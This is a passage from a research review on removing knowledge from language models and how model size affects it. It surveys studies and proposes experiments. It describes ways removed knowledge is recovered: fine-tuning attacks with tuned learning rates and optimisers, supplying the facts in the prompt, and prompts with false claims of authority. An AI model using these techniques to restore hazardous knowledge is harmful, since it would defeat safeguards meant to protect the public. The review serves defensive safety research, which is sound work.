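log-odds of the score = 1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19

where P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of papers. For a topic with 10,000 papers, this gives a score of about 0.12 at 8 billion parameters and 0.35 at 70 billion. With a million papers, the scores rise to about 0.25 and 0.57. Size alone explained 42% of the variation in scores, and topic frequency another 18%.

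Larger models mainly gain knowledge of less common material. Among the real references that Llama 3.1 recalled, the median paper had 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter version and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. In Christoph and colleagues' Wikipedia models, the larger versions also did better on rare facts.

Smith and colleagues explain the formula in terms of signal and noise. A model stores more facts than it has separate directions in its activations, so the facts overlap and interfere. Frequent facts have a stronger signal, and larger models have more directions and therefore less interference. The model recalls a fact when the fact's signal is stronger than the interference.

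If this is right, a developer has to weaken a common fact in a large model a lot before the model stops recalling it. A developer who stops as soon as the model fails the test may leave the fact just below the recall threshold, where a little fine-tuning could restore it. This is only a conjecture, because Smith and colleagues did not unlearn anything, but it fits the biographies that survived in Krishnan and colleagues' models.

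The formula does not fully separate size from exposure. S has the same value for every model, so if larger models trained on more text, the coefficient for size includes the effect of that extra text. If exposure grew tenfold with every tenfold increase in parameters, and ten times as many mentions had the same effect as ten times as many papers, exposure would account for 0.46 of the size coefficient of 1.48, or nearly a third. Its share could be larger, because S is a weak measure of repetition, since additional papers on a topic add new facts as well as repeating old ones.

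The test covers only scholarly references in English, and the percentages depend on the range of models and topics tested. One of the researchers co-founded the service that checked the references. The others compared its verdicts with human ratings and found 94% agreement. The service did not accept any invented references as real.

### How the training text presented the fact

How often a fact appears in training may matter less for removing it than how it is written. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) fine-tuned models on the same invented facts written in different ways, then applied the same unlearning methods to each. One dataset held 862 facts about 100 people, mostly family relationships and biographical details.

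The researchers used gradient ascent and the task vector method, which involves training a copy of the model until it overfits the forget set, then subtracting a multiple of the resulting weight change from the original model. As unlearning got stronger, they recorded how much the model still knew of the facts to forget and of the facts to keep, both as a share of its starting level. The area under the resulting curve is 0.5 if both kinds of knowledge disappeared at the same rate, and higher if the targeted facts disappeared faster. The table shows the results for gradient ascent with one wording of each fact in the forget set.

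| How the fine-tuning data presented the facts | Llama2-7B | Gemma2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| One wording for every fact | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Three wordings for the facts to forget, one for the rest | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| One wording for the facts to forget, three for the rest | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Three wordings for every fact | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Many facts woven into one paragraph | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| The same paragraphs, forgetting everything about a person | 0.56 | 0.55 |
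| One paragraph, with a separate sentence for each fact | 0.61 | 0.57 |

Extra wordings made the targeted facts harder to remove when only those facts had them. When every fact had three wordings, unlearning worked at least as well as before. Wu and colleagues suggest that varied descriptions lead a model to organise its knowledge in a way that makes single facts easier to target. They found the same broad pattern with a second dataset and with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

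Compute-optimal training gives larger models a longer corpus, which increases their exposure to every fact, including those the developer wants to keep. This is closer to giving every fact three wordings than to giving three wordings only to the targeted facts. The common people in Krishnan and colleagues' study, however, appeared more often than the people in the retain set. A fact may therefore be hard to remove because it is common relative to the retained facts. If so, a longer corpus would not necessarily make removal harder. The area measures only the trade-off during unlearning, not how quickly the facts would return.

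Facts in the same paragraph were the hardest to separate. An area of about 0.5 means the model lost facts it was supposed to keep as fast as it lost the targeted ones. Deeb and Roger found that facts from pretraining survive unlearning better than facts taught by fine-tuning. One reason might be that ordinary web text is full of paragraphs that combine several facts.

Neither set of experiments separates the effect of repetition from the effect of varied wording. Three wordings also meant three times as many training examples, and the biographies that appeared ten times as often came in different wordings. Repeating an identical sentence ten times could well have a different effect. Wu and colleagues also taught all their facts by fine-tuning, so their results may not carry over to pretraining.

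### What an imperfect filter leaves behind

A filter rarely reduces exposure to zero. Marosi and Antal found in chess that models whose training data kept 3% of the replies to check regained the skill with a quarter as much training as models whose data kept none. That ratio comes from two models of 9.7 million parameters and has a 95% interval of 0.21 to 0.31. A filter that is 97% complete can therefore lose most of the protection that a perfect one would give.

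The leftover 3% is less useful to the model than its size suggests. A chess model that trains on 619 million tokens would keep about 1.3 million replies to check. From the same point, a model that had kept none regained the skill with about 930,000 tokens, including about 66,000 replies to check. The leftovers contained about 20 times as many examples as the retraining data, but the model didn't learn the skill from them.

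The thinning relation, which weighs a skill's own examples against the rest of the corpus, may explain this. Most chess positions teach the model to ignore check, and the 3% of check examples left after removal don't outweigh them, however long training continues. When all the check examples are restored, the balance shifts quickly. In this case, the remaining examples' share of the corpus matters more than their number, so a larger model with a longer corpus would gain little from the extra leftover examples alone.

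An isolated fact may be different, because little else in the corpus contradicts it. If a fact appears 1,000 times in the corpus of a 1-billion-parameter model and 10,000 times in that of a 10-billion-parameter model, a filter that misses 3% of mentions leaves 30 in the first corpus and 300 in the second. Christoph and colleagues' models needed between 110 and 840 mentions for an even chance of answering correctly, so the larger model might recall the fact without any fine-tuning. The estimate is crude, because their models trained on a much shorter corpus in which each mention made up a larger share of the text.

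A document filter's error rate can also understate how much it leaves. For a filter that discards documents and replaces them with others from the same source, Marosi and Antal's formula for chess can be written as

share of the subject left = (1 − r) / (1 − p × r)

where r is the share of relevant documents that the filter catches and p is the share of all documents that contain the subject. About 94% of chess games contain a check. A filter that catches 97% of them therefore leaves checks at 35% of their original density, because games without any check are so scarce. Reducing the density to 3% requires a filter that catches 99.8%. For a subject found in only 0.2% of documents, a filter that catches 97% does leave about 3%.

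The programming language Rust is closer to this second case, and the evidence for a head start is weaker there. The 7-billion-parameter model that had kept 3% of its Rust knowledge closed half of its gap with 2.1% of the tokens needed from scratch. Smaller models that had kept nothing of a subject needed 4.7% on average. But the range that Marosi and Antal predicted from those smaller models includes 2.1%, so the remaining 3% may have made no difference.

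### Varying size and exposure separately

Smith and colleagues call for pretraining experiments that vary how often a concept appears without changing the model's capacity. Marosi and Antal's filtering experiments offer a template. They trained 48 models with 20 million to 300 million parameters, filtering astronomy, Rust and Chinese out of each model's training data to different degrees. Each run therefore tested one exposure level for each of the three subjects, which saves a lot of compute.

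The same approach could separate size from exposure for factual knowledge:

1. Invent several thousand people and divide them at random into groups that appear 0, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 times in the corpus. Every model then contains all the exposures.
2. Write half of each group's biographies in varied wording and repeat the other half word for word. This separates variety from repetition.
3. Pretrain models of at least four sizes, from about 100 million to 10 billion parameters. At each size, use one corpus of a fixed length and one of 20 tokens per parameter, with the same number of mentions in both, so that the count of mentions and their share of the text vary separately.
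4. Unlearn an equal number of people from each group, stopping at the same test score. Repeat the unlearning with retain sets of rare people and of common people, to see whether relative frequency matters.
5. Fine-tune each model on some of the unlearned people and test it on the others, as Deeb and Roger did. The group with no mentions shows how much the model can guess.
6. In a second set of models, filter the biographies so that 0%, 3% or 10% of the mentions remain, and measure how many fine-tuning tokens bring the facts back.

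Fitting the formula for recovery tokens to the fixed-length runs gives s from the differences between sizes and e from the differences between groups. The compute-optimal runs then test the formula, because a tenfold increase in both size and exposure should change the tokens needed by a factor of 10^(s + e). If it doesn't, the formula is too simple, perhaps because exposure matters more in small models or because a fact's share of the training text matters more than the number of times it appears.

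If s is close to zero and e is clearly negative, a developer could test a removal on a small model instead of a large one, provided that the small model had trained on the removed facts as many times as the large one. The developer could ensure this by adding extra copies of those facts to the small model's corpus.

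## Whether larger models recover removed knowledge from the prompt alone

Relearning changes a model's weights, so an attacker needs a copy of the model or a developer who sells fine-tuning. But anyone who can prompt the model can put the missing information in the prompt. Using information or examples in the prompt without changing the weights is called in-context learning, and models got much better at it as they grew. If larger models can do more with a few lines of text, removing knowledge from them may offer less protection, even if the removal holds up well against fine-tuning.

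### How learning from the prompt grew with size

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3 and compared eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Each model did the same tasks with an instruction alone, with one solved example, and with as many examples as fitted in the prompt, usually 10 to 100. Average accuracy over 42 benchmarks rose with size in every condition, and fastest with many examples. The largest model scored 64.3% on trivia questions with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. It could also use an invented word correctly after a single definition, which is close to what it would need to do for a user to restore a removed concept.

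Brown and colleagues leave open whether a model learns a new task from the examples in its prompt or recognises one that it saw in training. This matters for knowledge removal because a model that was never trained on the knowledge cannot recognise it and has to get all of it from the prompt.

A harder test is whether a model will follow a prompt that contradicts its training. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) gave models examples with the labels swapped, such as film reviews with every positive review labelled "negative". It scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples would score well below the 50% expected from guessing. Small models hardly changed their answers. The largest ones followed the swapped labels, and accuracy for one OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. When the labels were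 replaced with meaningless ones such as "foo" and "bar", larger models lost less accuracy than small ones and gained more from extra examples.

Parameter count alone didn't decide the result. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 dropped only to about guessing level. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%, but the versions also trained to follow instructions stayed at or above guessing level at every size up to 540 billion parameters. *Symbol tuning*, which fine-tunes a model on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels, partly restored the ability at every size tested, according to *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023).

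These models are all several years old, and there seems to be no comparable set of sizes for current ones. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) covers only small models. With inverted examples, the models' answers matched the inverted label 51.6% of the time on one set of film reviews and 52.6% on another, so the examples confused the models without teaching them the new rule. This result resembles GPT-3's. The paper also reports that no answer matched both the true label and the inverted one, which is true by definition when there are only two labels.

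### The argument that removal limits recall but not use

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that in-context learning undermines knowledge removal as a way to control what a model can do. They use "ununlearning" to mean supplying removed or never-learned knowledge through the prompt.

Their example is a model that must not reason about tigers. It knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. Even if a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, the model still knows what cats, size and stripes are, so a user can define a tiger in one sentence and the model can reason about it as before. To prevent this, the developer would also have to remove "big" and "striped", and the model could then no longer reason properly about zebras. In the same way, a model that answers school chemistry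 questions retains much of what it needs to follow a description of an explosive under another name.

The argument applies even to a model retrained from scratch without the forget set, and so to perfect filtering of the training data. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs. They restrict this claim to dangerous or forbidden content. If the aim is privacy, a model doesn't leak a person's address by discussing it after the user has typed it in.

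They ran no experiments, and their examples combine two situations that may depend on size differently. If the prompt contains the answer, the model only has to read it. If the prompt contains only some of the pieces, the model has to supply the rest from its own knowledge and reasoning. Larger models know more and reason better, so size should matter more in the second case. Rathi and Radford had this in mind when they suggested that filtering might become less effective beyond some model size.

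One reply is that a user who already has the dangerous text gains little from a model that can read it. O'Brien and colleagues make this point about search tools, since a person could run the same search without the model. This argument is strong when the text contains the answer outright. It is weaker when the user has the papers but lacks the skill to apply them, because a capable model would add that skill.

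A company that runs the model on its own servers can control the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping dual-use knowledge in a separate database that the model can consult only for trusted users. This would make use of a filtered model's ability to recover knowledge from its prompt, which is otherwise a weakness of filtering. Shumailov and colleagues expect input filters to have limits, because whether a question is dangerous can depend on its context. They also doubt that a developer can just teach a model that a subject is forbidden, because the developer would have to foresee the harmful uses, and attackers could learn from each refusal which recipes are worth pursuing. None of these controls works once the weights are released, because whoever runs the model then decides what goes into the prompt.

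### When the prompt contains the answer

O'Brien and colleagues tested the simplest case on their filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models. They took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write a multiple-choice question on each. Each question was meant to be one that an expert could answer without help and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. Each model then answered the questions with and without the abstract in the prompt.

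The filtered models did well when given the abstract. The same models had resisted 305 million tokens of fine-tuning, so the strongest defence against fine-tuning did not protect against the prompt attack. The prompt attack is also cheaper to prepare. O'Brien and colleagues think that collecting good fine-tuning data could be a real obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. For the prompt attack, an attacker needs only a relevant passage, though they need a new one for each question.

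By contrast, filtered models with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, failed many of the questions even when the prompt contained the answer. Sixteen solved questions in the prompt, none containing the answer to the test question, also helped the filtered models more than those with circuit breaking. But when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models first and then supplied the abstract, every defence failed, including the combination of filtering and circuit breaking. This is probably because fine-tuning undid the circuit breaking and the abstract restored the information that filtering had removed.

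We also can't learn much about the effect of size from this test, because the questions were trivial for any careful reader. A model of 6.9 billion parameters can already read an abstract, so a larger one has little room to do better.

Unlearning often stops a model from using removed facts supplied in the prompt, as well as from recalling them, and some researchers regard this as a fault. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* that a person may want a model to forget a private record but still help when they paste that record into the prompt. They used six methods to unlearn 5% of the invented authors in TOFU, then asked about those authors with the correct answer in the prompt. Another model graded the replies from 0 to 1. The table gives the scores for three of the methods, with and without an added loss term that keeps the model's replies close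 to the original model's when the prompt supplies the facts.

| Method | Gemma-2B-IT | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2B-IT, added term | Qwen3-8B, added term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| RMU | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| UNDIAL | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

UNDIAL trains the model towards altered answers for the forget set instead of penalising the original ones. It preserved the use of supplied facts best of the three, but it also left the most knowledge in the model, which scored about 0.38 on the same questions without the facts in the prompt. RMU nearly eliminated both the remaining knowledge and the ability to use supplied facts. It scrambles activations on forget text, including passages about a forgotten author in the prompt, so the model can't process them and produces gibberish.

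The added term barely changed the scores on unaided questions. A developer can therefore choose, more or less separately, whether a model recalls a subject and whether it can use what the user supplies. The term would be a mistake for a dangerous subject, since it trains the model in the ability that Shumailov and colleagues worry about. Peng and colleagues limit their proposal to harmless but protected content.

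The larger model, Qwen, scored higher than Gemma with all three unmodified methods. But on a second measure, word overlap with the correct answer, Gemma scored higher for NPO (0.55 against 0.46). The two models also come from different developers, so comparing only these two can't separate the effect of size from their other differences.

### Prompts that only change the wording

A prompt can also bring out knowledge that remains after unlearning, even if the prompt supplies none of it. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) used two methods to unlearn facts about Harry Potter and US senators in four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. One method was gradient ascent with a penalty on changes elsewhere. The other, WHP, trains the model to continue forget-set prompts with generic text. They then asked the same questions both plainly and with a false claim of authority,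 such as being an official who needs a record confirmed.

Shah and colleagues report that larger models recovered less of the Harry Potter material, which would favour the view that removal holds better in larger models. That conclusion depends on dividing the gain in recall by the starting score. After gradient ascent, the claim of authority raised the smallest model's recall from 4.3% to 20.7% and the largest model's from 16.0% to 31.7%, a gain of about 16 percentage points for each. The smallest model's relative gain is nearly four times as large only because its recall started lower.

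With the senators and WHP, the trend was the opposite by either measure. The largest model rose from 30.3% to 48.7%, while the smallest fell from 6.0% to 5.7%. The smallest model was also from a different family than the other three, and larger models probably knew more about senators before unlearning. The results do not support a general trend with size.

Naming related people and things in the question had a much larger effect. Shah and colleagues rewrote vague prompts this way, for example by replacing "the legislation" with the name of the bill. The rewritten prompts raised recall from 11% to 69% after unlearning with WHP, but lowered it from 13% to 4% after unlearning with gradient ascent. They take this as evidence that WHP leaves the route to a fact intact while gradient ascent damages it, although a more specific question may also reveal part of the answer.

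### Rebuilding an algorithm from hints

In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested the case in which the model has to supply some of the pieces itself. They chose 20 classic algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding shortest paths, and unlearned them one at a time from three models. Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Qwen3-4B-Instruct each have 4 billion parameters, but only the first writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Gemma-4-12B has 12 billion parameters and also reasons at length.

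To make the model unlearn an algorithm, Zhao and colleagues first trained it to decline questions about the algorithm. They then used reinforcement learning to reward readable replies that revealed nothing about the algorithm. Afterwards, between 90% and 96% of replies to test questions revealed nothing about it, on average.

The models then had to solve a programming problem that required the missing algorithm. They could run code, and after each failure another copy of the same model commented on what had gone wrong. A solution counted only if it passed the tests within a time limit too short for slower methods. Some prompts contained only the problem and the required speed, some added a general hint, and some added a full step-by-step description in words. The table shows the share of 128 attempts per algorithm that succeeded, averaged over the 20 algorithms.

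| Model | Before unlearning, no hint | After, no hint | After, general hint | After, step-by-step | Algorithms recovered with no hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 38.0% | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.7% | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% | 10 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 80.3% | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% | 11 |

Without hints, 9 of the 20 algorithms were never recovered by any model. A general hint reduced that number to 4, and with step-by-step instructions, each algorithm was recovered by at least one model. This is the closest to an experimental test of Shumailov and colleagues' argument, and the results support it when the prompt fully describes the missing knowledge. Otherwise, removal still considerably limits a model of this size.

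The reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, did far better than Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which is the same size. Part of the gap existed before unlearning, when Qwen3-4B-Instruct already solved fewer problems. But Qwen3-4B-Instruct also kept only 17% of its original success rate without hints, while Qwen3-4B-Thinking kept 37%. Tripling the size made less difference. Gemma-4-12B recovered one more algorithm than Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Prim's method for connecting points with the lowest total weight, in 4 of 128 attempts.

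Only one pair of models shows the effect of reasoning at a fixed size, and only one pair of reasoning models differs in size, with each model from a different developer. Zhao and colleagues also ran the unlearning only once for each algorithm and model, so the 128 attempts don't show how much the results vary between runs. Unlearning also damaged the models unequally. Gemma's average score on a mathematics competition fell from 82% to 68%, while Qwen3-4B-Thinking's fell from 81% to 77%. Gemma also revealed the algorithms slightly more often after unlearning. The first difference would understate what a larger model can rebuild, and the second would overstate it.

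A model that recovers a removed algorithm may be remembering it rather than reinventing it. The models recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms that a programming site rates as easiest and none of the 6 it rates as hardest, which fits with their having reinvented the simple ones. But simple algorithms probably also appear more often in training text, and Krishnan and colleagues found that common facts survive unlearning better. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper limit on reinvention.

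They also tested four reasoning models without changing their weights. At each step they blocked the tokens that would begin an algorithm's name, so the model could use the algorithm but not name it.

| Model | Success rate, no hint | Success rate, names blocked | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.7% | 57.9% | 28% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 93.8% | 75.9% | 19% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 80.3% | 48.9% | 39% |
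| Gemma-4-31B | 98.6% | 77.8% | 21% |

In both families the larger model lost less, and the gap was widest on some of the hardest algorithms. On Pollard's rho, a method for factoring numbers, the success rate fell to zero in the two smaller models, while the larger ones still succeeded in 37.5% and 62.5% of attempts. Larger models seem to have more ways to reach what they know without using its name. However, all four models still had the knowledge in their weights, so these results show how well they get around a blocked cue, not how well they replace missing knowledge. The two Qwen models also belong to different generations, so the difference between them may not be due to size alone.

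### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have applied one removal method to several sizes of the same model family and then measured recovery from the prompt. Di Gennaro and colleagues come closest with their Qwen2.5 models, but neither their original nor their reworded prompts supplied any of the removed knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues list how scale affects filtering as a question for future work.

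The experiment can use a released model family with at least four sizes, so no model needs to be pretrained from scratch. Researchers would invent a subject, such as a fictional disease with a few hundred facts about its causes and treatment. The released models have never trained on it, so they can serve as the never-trained models without further training. Researchers would then continue pretraining a copy of each model on documents about the disease, and unlearn the subject from every copy with the same method. The settings should be chosen separately for each size, so that all the unlearned models score equally badly on direct questions and lose about the same amount of general ability.

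Every model would then answer the same questions with four kinds of prompt: the question alone, solved questions about other facts, separate facts that together imply the answer, and a passage that states the answer. Testing each kind with and without step-by-step reasoning would show whether Zhao and colleagues' result holds for more than one pair of models. The difficulty of recovery here is the number of prompt tokens a model needs to reach a fixed score, which can be compared directly across sizes.

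If larger never-trained models need fewer prompt tokens, the improvement comes from better reading and reasoning, since these models have no trace of the subject. If the unlearned models need fewer tokens than the never-trained ones, the prompt is reviving something that unlearning left behind. If they need more, as RMU's results suggest they might, the method is impairing their ability to use information in the prompt as well as their recall, and the comparison would show whether this effect weakens as models grow. Deeb and Roger found that facts taught this way are easier to erase than those learned in ordinary pretraining, so checking the result on real knowledge would still require a family of models trained on filtered data.

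## Whether removal and attack settings carry over between model sizes

A removal learning rate or forget-loss strength that suits a model with 1 billion parameters may be too weak or too harsh for one with 30 billion. If it is too weak, the larger model keeps knowledge that it could have lost. If it is too harsh, the model also loses other abilities, and a badly damaged model may look resistant to relearning because it learns everything poorly. The attack's settings may also suit one size better than another. Rathi and Radford chose the best attack learning rate for each model but ran RMU with identical settings at every size, so their removal settings may still have been poorly matched to some models.

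### RMU's coefficient and the length of activations

RMU pushes activations on forget text towards c·u, where u is a random direction and c is the steering coefficient. Whether a given c is large depends on the length of those activations, meaning the square root of the sum of their squared entries. Activations in larger models have more entries, so if the typical entry stays the same size, an activation with four times as many entries is twice as long. Activations also tend to get longer from layer to layer, because each layer adds its output to a running total.

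Suppose that unlearning moves an activation h halfway to c·u. In thousands of dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to h, so the activation turns by an angle given by

tan(angle) = c ÷ length of h

If the coefficient c equals the length of the activation h, the activation turns by 45 degrees. If h is ten times as long as c, it turns by about 6 degrees. The direction matters more than the length because most current language models rescale activations to a standard length before each layer uses them. A coefficient that disrupts a small model can therefore leave a large one almost unchanged. However, the forget loss starts at roughly the squared length of h plus c², so raising c can make it outweigh a retain loss whose weight the developer chose for a smaller c.

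Li and colleagues tuned RMU separately for each model and gave Yi-34B a far larger coefficient than Zephyr-7B. The two models' similar scores after unlearning probably depended on this tuning.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, used RMU with the same settings (c = 2, layers 5 to 7) to unlearn computer-security knowledge from Zephyr-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. They then fine-tuned each model for one pass over harmless text. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP security questions, where guessing scores about 25%.

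| Model | Original | After RMU | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 44.6% | 27.0% | 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58.3% | 47.9% | 55.2% |

RMU removed 90% of Zephyr's above-chance score but only 31% of Qwen's. Relearning then restored 15 points to Zephyr and 7 to Qwen, but Qwen had much less to regain, so its smaller gain doesn't show that the larger model resists relearning better. Qwen's MMLU score had fallen by only 0.6 points, so there was room to apply RMU more strongly. The coefficient may not be the only reason for the difference, since the two models come from different developers and layers 5 to 7 are at an earlier relative depth in Qwen, which has more layers.

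Chen and colleagues also ran gradient ascent combined with a retain loss, using the default settings of OpenUnlearning, a software package for knowledge-removal experiments. Both models dropped to chance accuracy on the security questions. The smaller model, Zephyr, also dropped to chance on MMLU, from 58.6% to 25.5%, while Qwen went from 78.8% to 72.6%.

Dang and colleagues proposed an adaptive version of RMU that replaces c with a multiple β of the length of the original model's activation on the same text. They found that ordinary RMU works less well on middle and later layers, while the adaptive version works on most layers. If longer activations also make ordinary RMU less effective in larger models, one value of β should carry over between sizes better than one value of c. Nobody seems to have tested this over a wide range of sizes, and the developer would still have to choose the layer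 and the retain weight.

### Published comparisons that keep or change settings

In *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning*, Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024) used a method called SKU to remove harmful answers from three models. SKU trains a copy of the model to give harmful answers, including answers that belong to other questions, and to respond to normal prompts differently from the original. It then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original model. The table compares SKU with the task vector method, which trains the copy only on harmful answers paired with their own questions. The last three columns give the share of replies to harmful prompts that GPT-4 judged harmful.

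| Model | Learning rate | Batch size | Original | SKU | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 | 54% | 3% | 29.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 | 57% | 3% | 35% |
| Llama-2-13B | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 | 55.5% | 3% | 37% |

SKU reached 3% at every size, but only with different settings. The learning rate for the 7-billion-parameter model was a tenth of the rate for the next smaller and next larger models, so it did not simply rise or fall with size. Liu and colleagues also changed the weights of the loss terms between OPT and Llama-2, and trained LoRA adapters only for Llama-2. These changes could also explain the apparent trend with size in the task vector results. Liu and colleagues did not test relearning.

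*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) presents CLReg, which adds a term to an existing unlearning loss to push the model's activations on forget examples away from those on retain examples. They added this term to the SimNPO loss with a weight of 1 at every model size and tested it on TOFU's invented authors. A combined score for forgetting and remaining ability, with a maximum of 1, rose by 0.050 for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, 0.097 with 3 billion and 0.045 with 8 billion. Tang and Khanna attribute the larger gain at 3 billion to SimNPO, which had left much more to unlearn at that size.

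A comparison of four versions of the CLReg term shows how tuning on one model size can mislead. One version raised SimNPO's score from 0.713 to 0.780 at 3 billion parameters but lowered it from 0.774 to 0.711 at 8 billion. A developer who had picked that version on the smaller model could have concluded that CLReg stops working as models grow, although another version reached 0.813 at 8 billion.

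A setting that is too harsh can also score about as well as a milder one. At 3 billion parameters, the combined score barely changed as Tang and Khanna raised the weight from 0.5 to 2, but the model's answers about the forgotten authors became increasingly repetitive and incoherent. Any answer, even an incoherent one, raises the score if it differs from the forgotten answer.

The best setting can depend on the data as much as on model size. For gradient ascent with a retain loss, Tang and Khanna gave the forget loss a weight of 0.01 when unlearning the Harry Potter books and 1 when unlearning news articles, both in Llama-2-7B. A developer who has adjusted settings for model size may therefore have to adjust them again for each subject. Settings can also differ between sizes because researchers change them to protect general ability, as Glarou and Jaggi did when they weakened DETER's suppression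 in their largest model.

### Carrying a learning rate across sizes

Pretraining has a partial solution to this problem. Common optimisers such as Adam divide each weight's gradient by a running average of its size, so a training step moves every weight by about the learning rate, however large the gradient is. A unit in a hidden layer adds up one contribution from each of its inputs, and the number of inputs grows with the layer's width. If the changes in the weights all push the same way, then

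change in the unit's output per step ∝ learning rate × width

With the same learning rate, a model twice as wide changes about twice as much in each step. The maximal update parameterisation (muP) divides the learning rate of the hidden layers by their width and adjusts the size of the starting weights and the scale of the output to match. A developer can then search for a good learning rate on a small model and use it on a much wider one.

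There seems to be no published test of muP for unlearning or relearning, and several of its assumptions fail there. The theory describes training from random weights, but unlearning and relearning start from pretrained ones. It deals with width, but larger models usually have more layers too. It also would not determine how to set RMU's coefficient, which depends on the length of the activation vectors.

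The argument is still a reason to distrust using the same learning rate for every model size. If it roughly holds for fine-tuning, a rate slightly too low for a small model could be about right for a larger one, which would then appear to relearn faster. A rate that is right for the small model could also damage the larger one, which would then appear to resist relearning.

### The attacker's learning rate and optimiser

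Chen and colleagues tested how much the attack's learning rate affects recovery at one model size. They unlearned a tenth of TOFU's invented authors from Llama-3.2-1B, then fine-tuned the model for one epoch on the forget and retain data with AdamW. They measured recovery by extraction strength, the share of an answer that the model can complete exactly when given the beginning. The "never-trained" model in the table was trained only on the invented authors that were not unlearned. The last column is a score for the RMU model's remaining ability.

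| Learning rate | Never-trained model | RMU | NPO | Ability left (RMU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.581 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.062 | 0.047 | 0.104 | 0.584 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.587 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.103 | 0.611 | 0.259 | 0.592 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.135 | 0.358 | 0.270 | 0.550 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.109 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.445 |

At the lowest rate, the attack recovered almost nothing, and RMU looked more robust than NPO. At twice that rate, RMU had lost most of its protection. At the highest rate, all the models lost much of their general ability, and the RMU and NPO models ended with the same extraction strength. The most effective rate was 2 × 10⁻⁵ for RMU and 5 × 10⁻⁵ for NPO.

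The optimiser made as much difference. With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the attack recovered nothing from any model, and adding momentum hardly helped. Adafactor ruined every model's general ability. Adagrad raised the extraction strength of the RMU model to 0.597 and of the NPO model to 0.208 while leaving general ability intact. Chen and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters more than the learning rate, but they ran all the optimisers at 10⁻⁴, which was already too high for AdamW. SGD moves each weight by the learning rate times its gradient, so the same rate may have been far too low for it. Their results show that the two settings have to be tuned together, but leave open whether SGD could recover the knowledge at a higher rate.

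Longer attacks recovered more. With AdamW at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, ten passes over the data raised extraction strength to 0.999 for RMU and 0.820 for NPO. The model that had never been trained on the removed text reached 0.365, so some of the increase was new learning rather than recovery.

The choice of attack data can make a larger model look more resistant to relearning. Averaged over three forget sets, fine-tuning on retain data alone raised the RMU model's extraction strength from 0.105 to 0.412 at 1 billion parameters, but only from 0.054 to 0.123 at 3 billion. When Chen and colleagues strengthened the attack by adding the forget data, the larger model's advantage disappeared, and extraction strength reached 0.742 at 1 billion parameters and 0.755 at 3 billion.

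They used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for their main attacks at every size up to 14 billion parameters, but varied it only at 1 billion. For NPO at that size, extraction strength rose by 0.052 at 10⁻⁵ and by 0.185 at the best rate. If the best rate changes with model size, a fixed rate will understate what an attack can recover by different amounts at different sizes. Rathi and Radford, and Lee and colleagues, avoided this by trying several rates on each model. Tuning gives a better estimate of what a determined attacker could do, but every model needs the same number of trials, because a model attacked with ten learning rates will tend to look weaker than one attacked with two.

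### Memory limits on the largest models

Tuning takes more compute on larger models, where it is most needed. In *UCD*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson (2025) tried to unlearn TOFU's fictitious authors from Llama-2-70B on eight Nvidia H200 processors with 141 GB of memory each. Gradient ascent needed all eight, while NPO and gradient ascent with a retain loss ran out of memory. They call every existing method infeasible at this size in the introduction, but their results show that gradient ascent fitted in memory.

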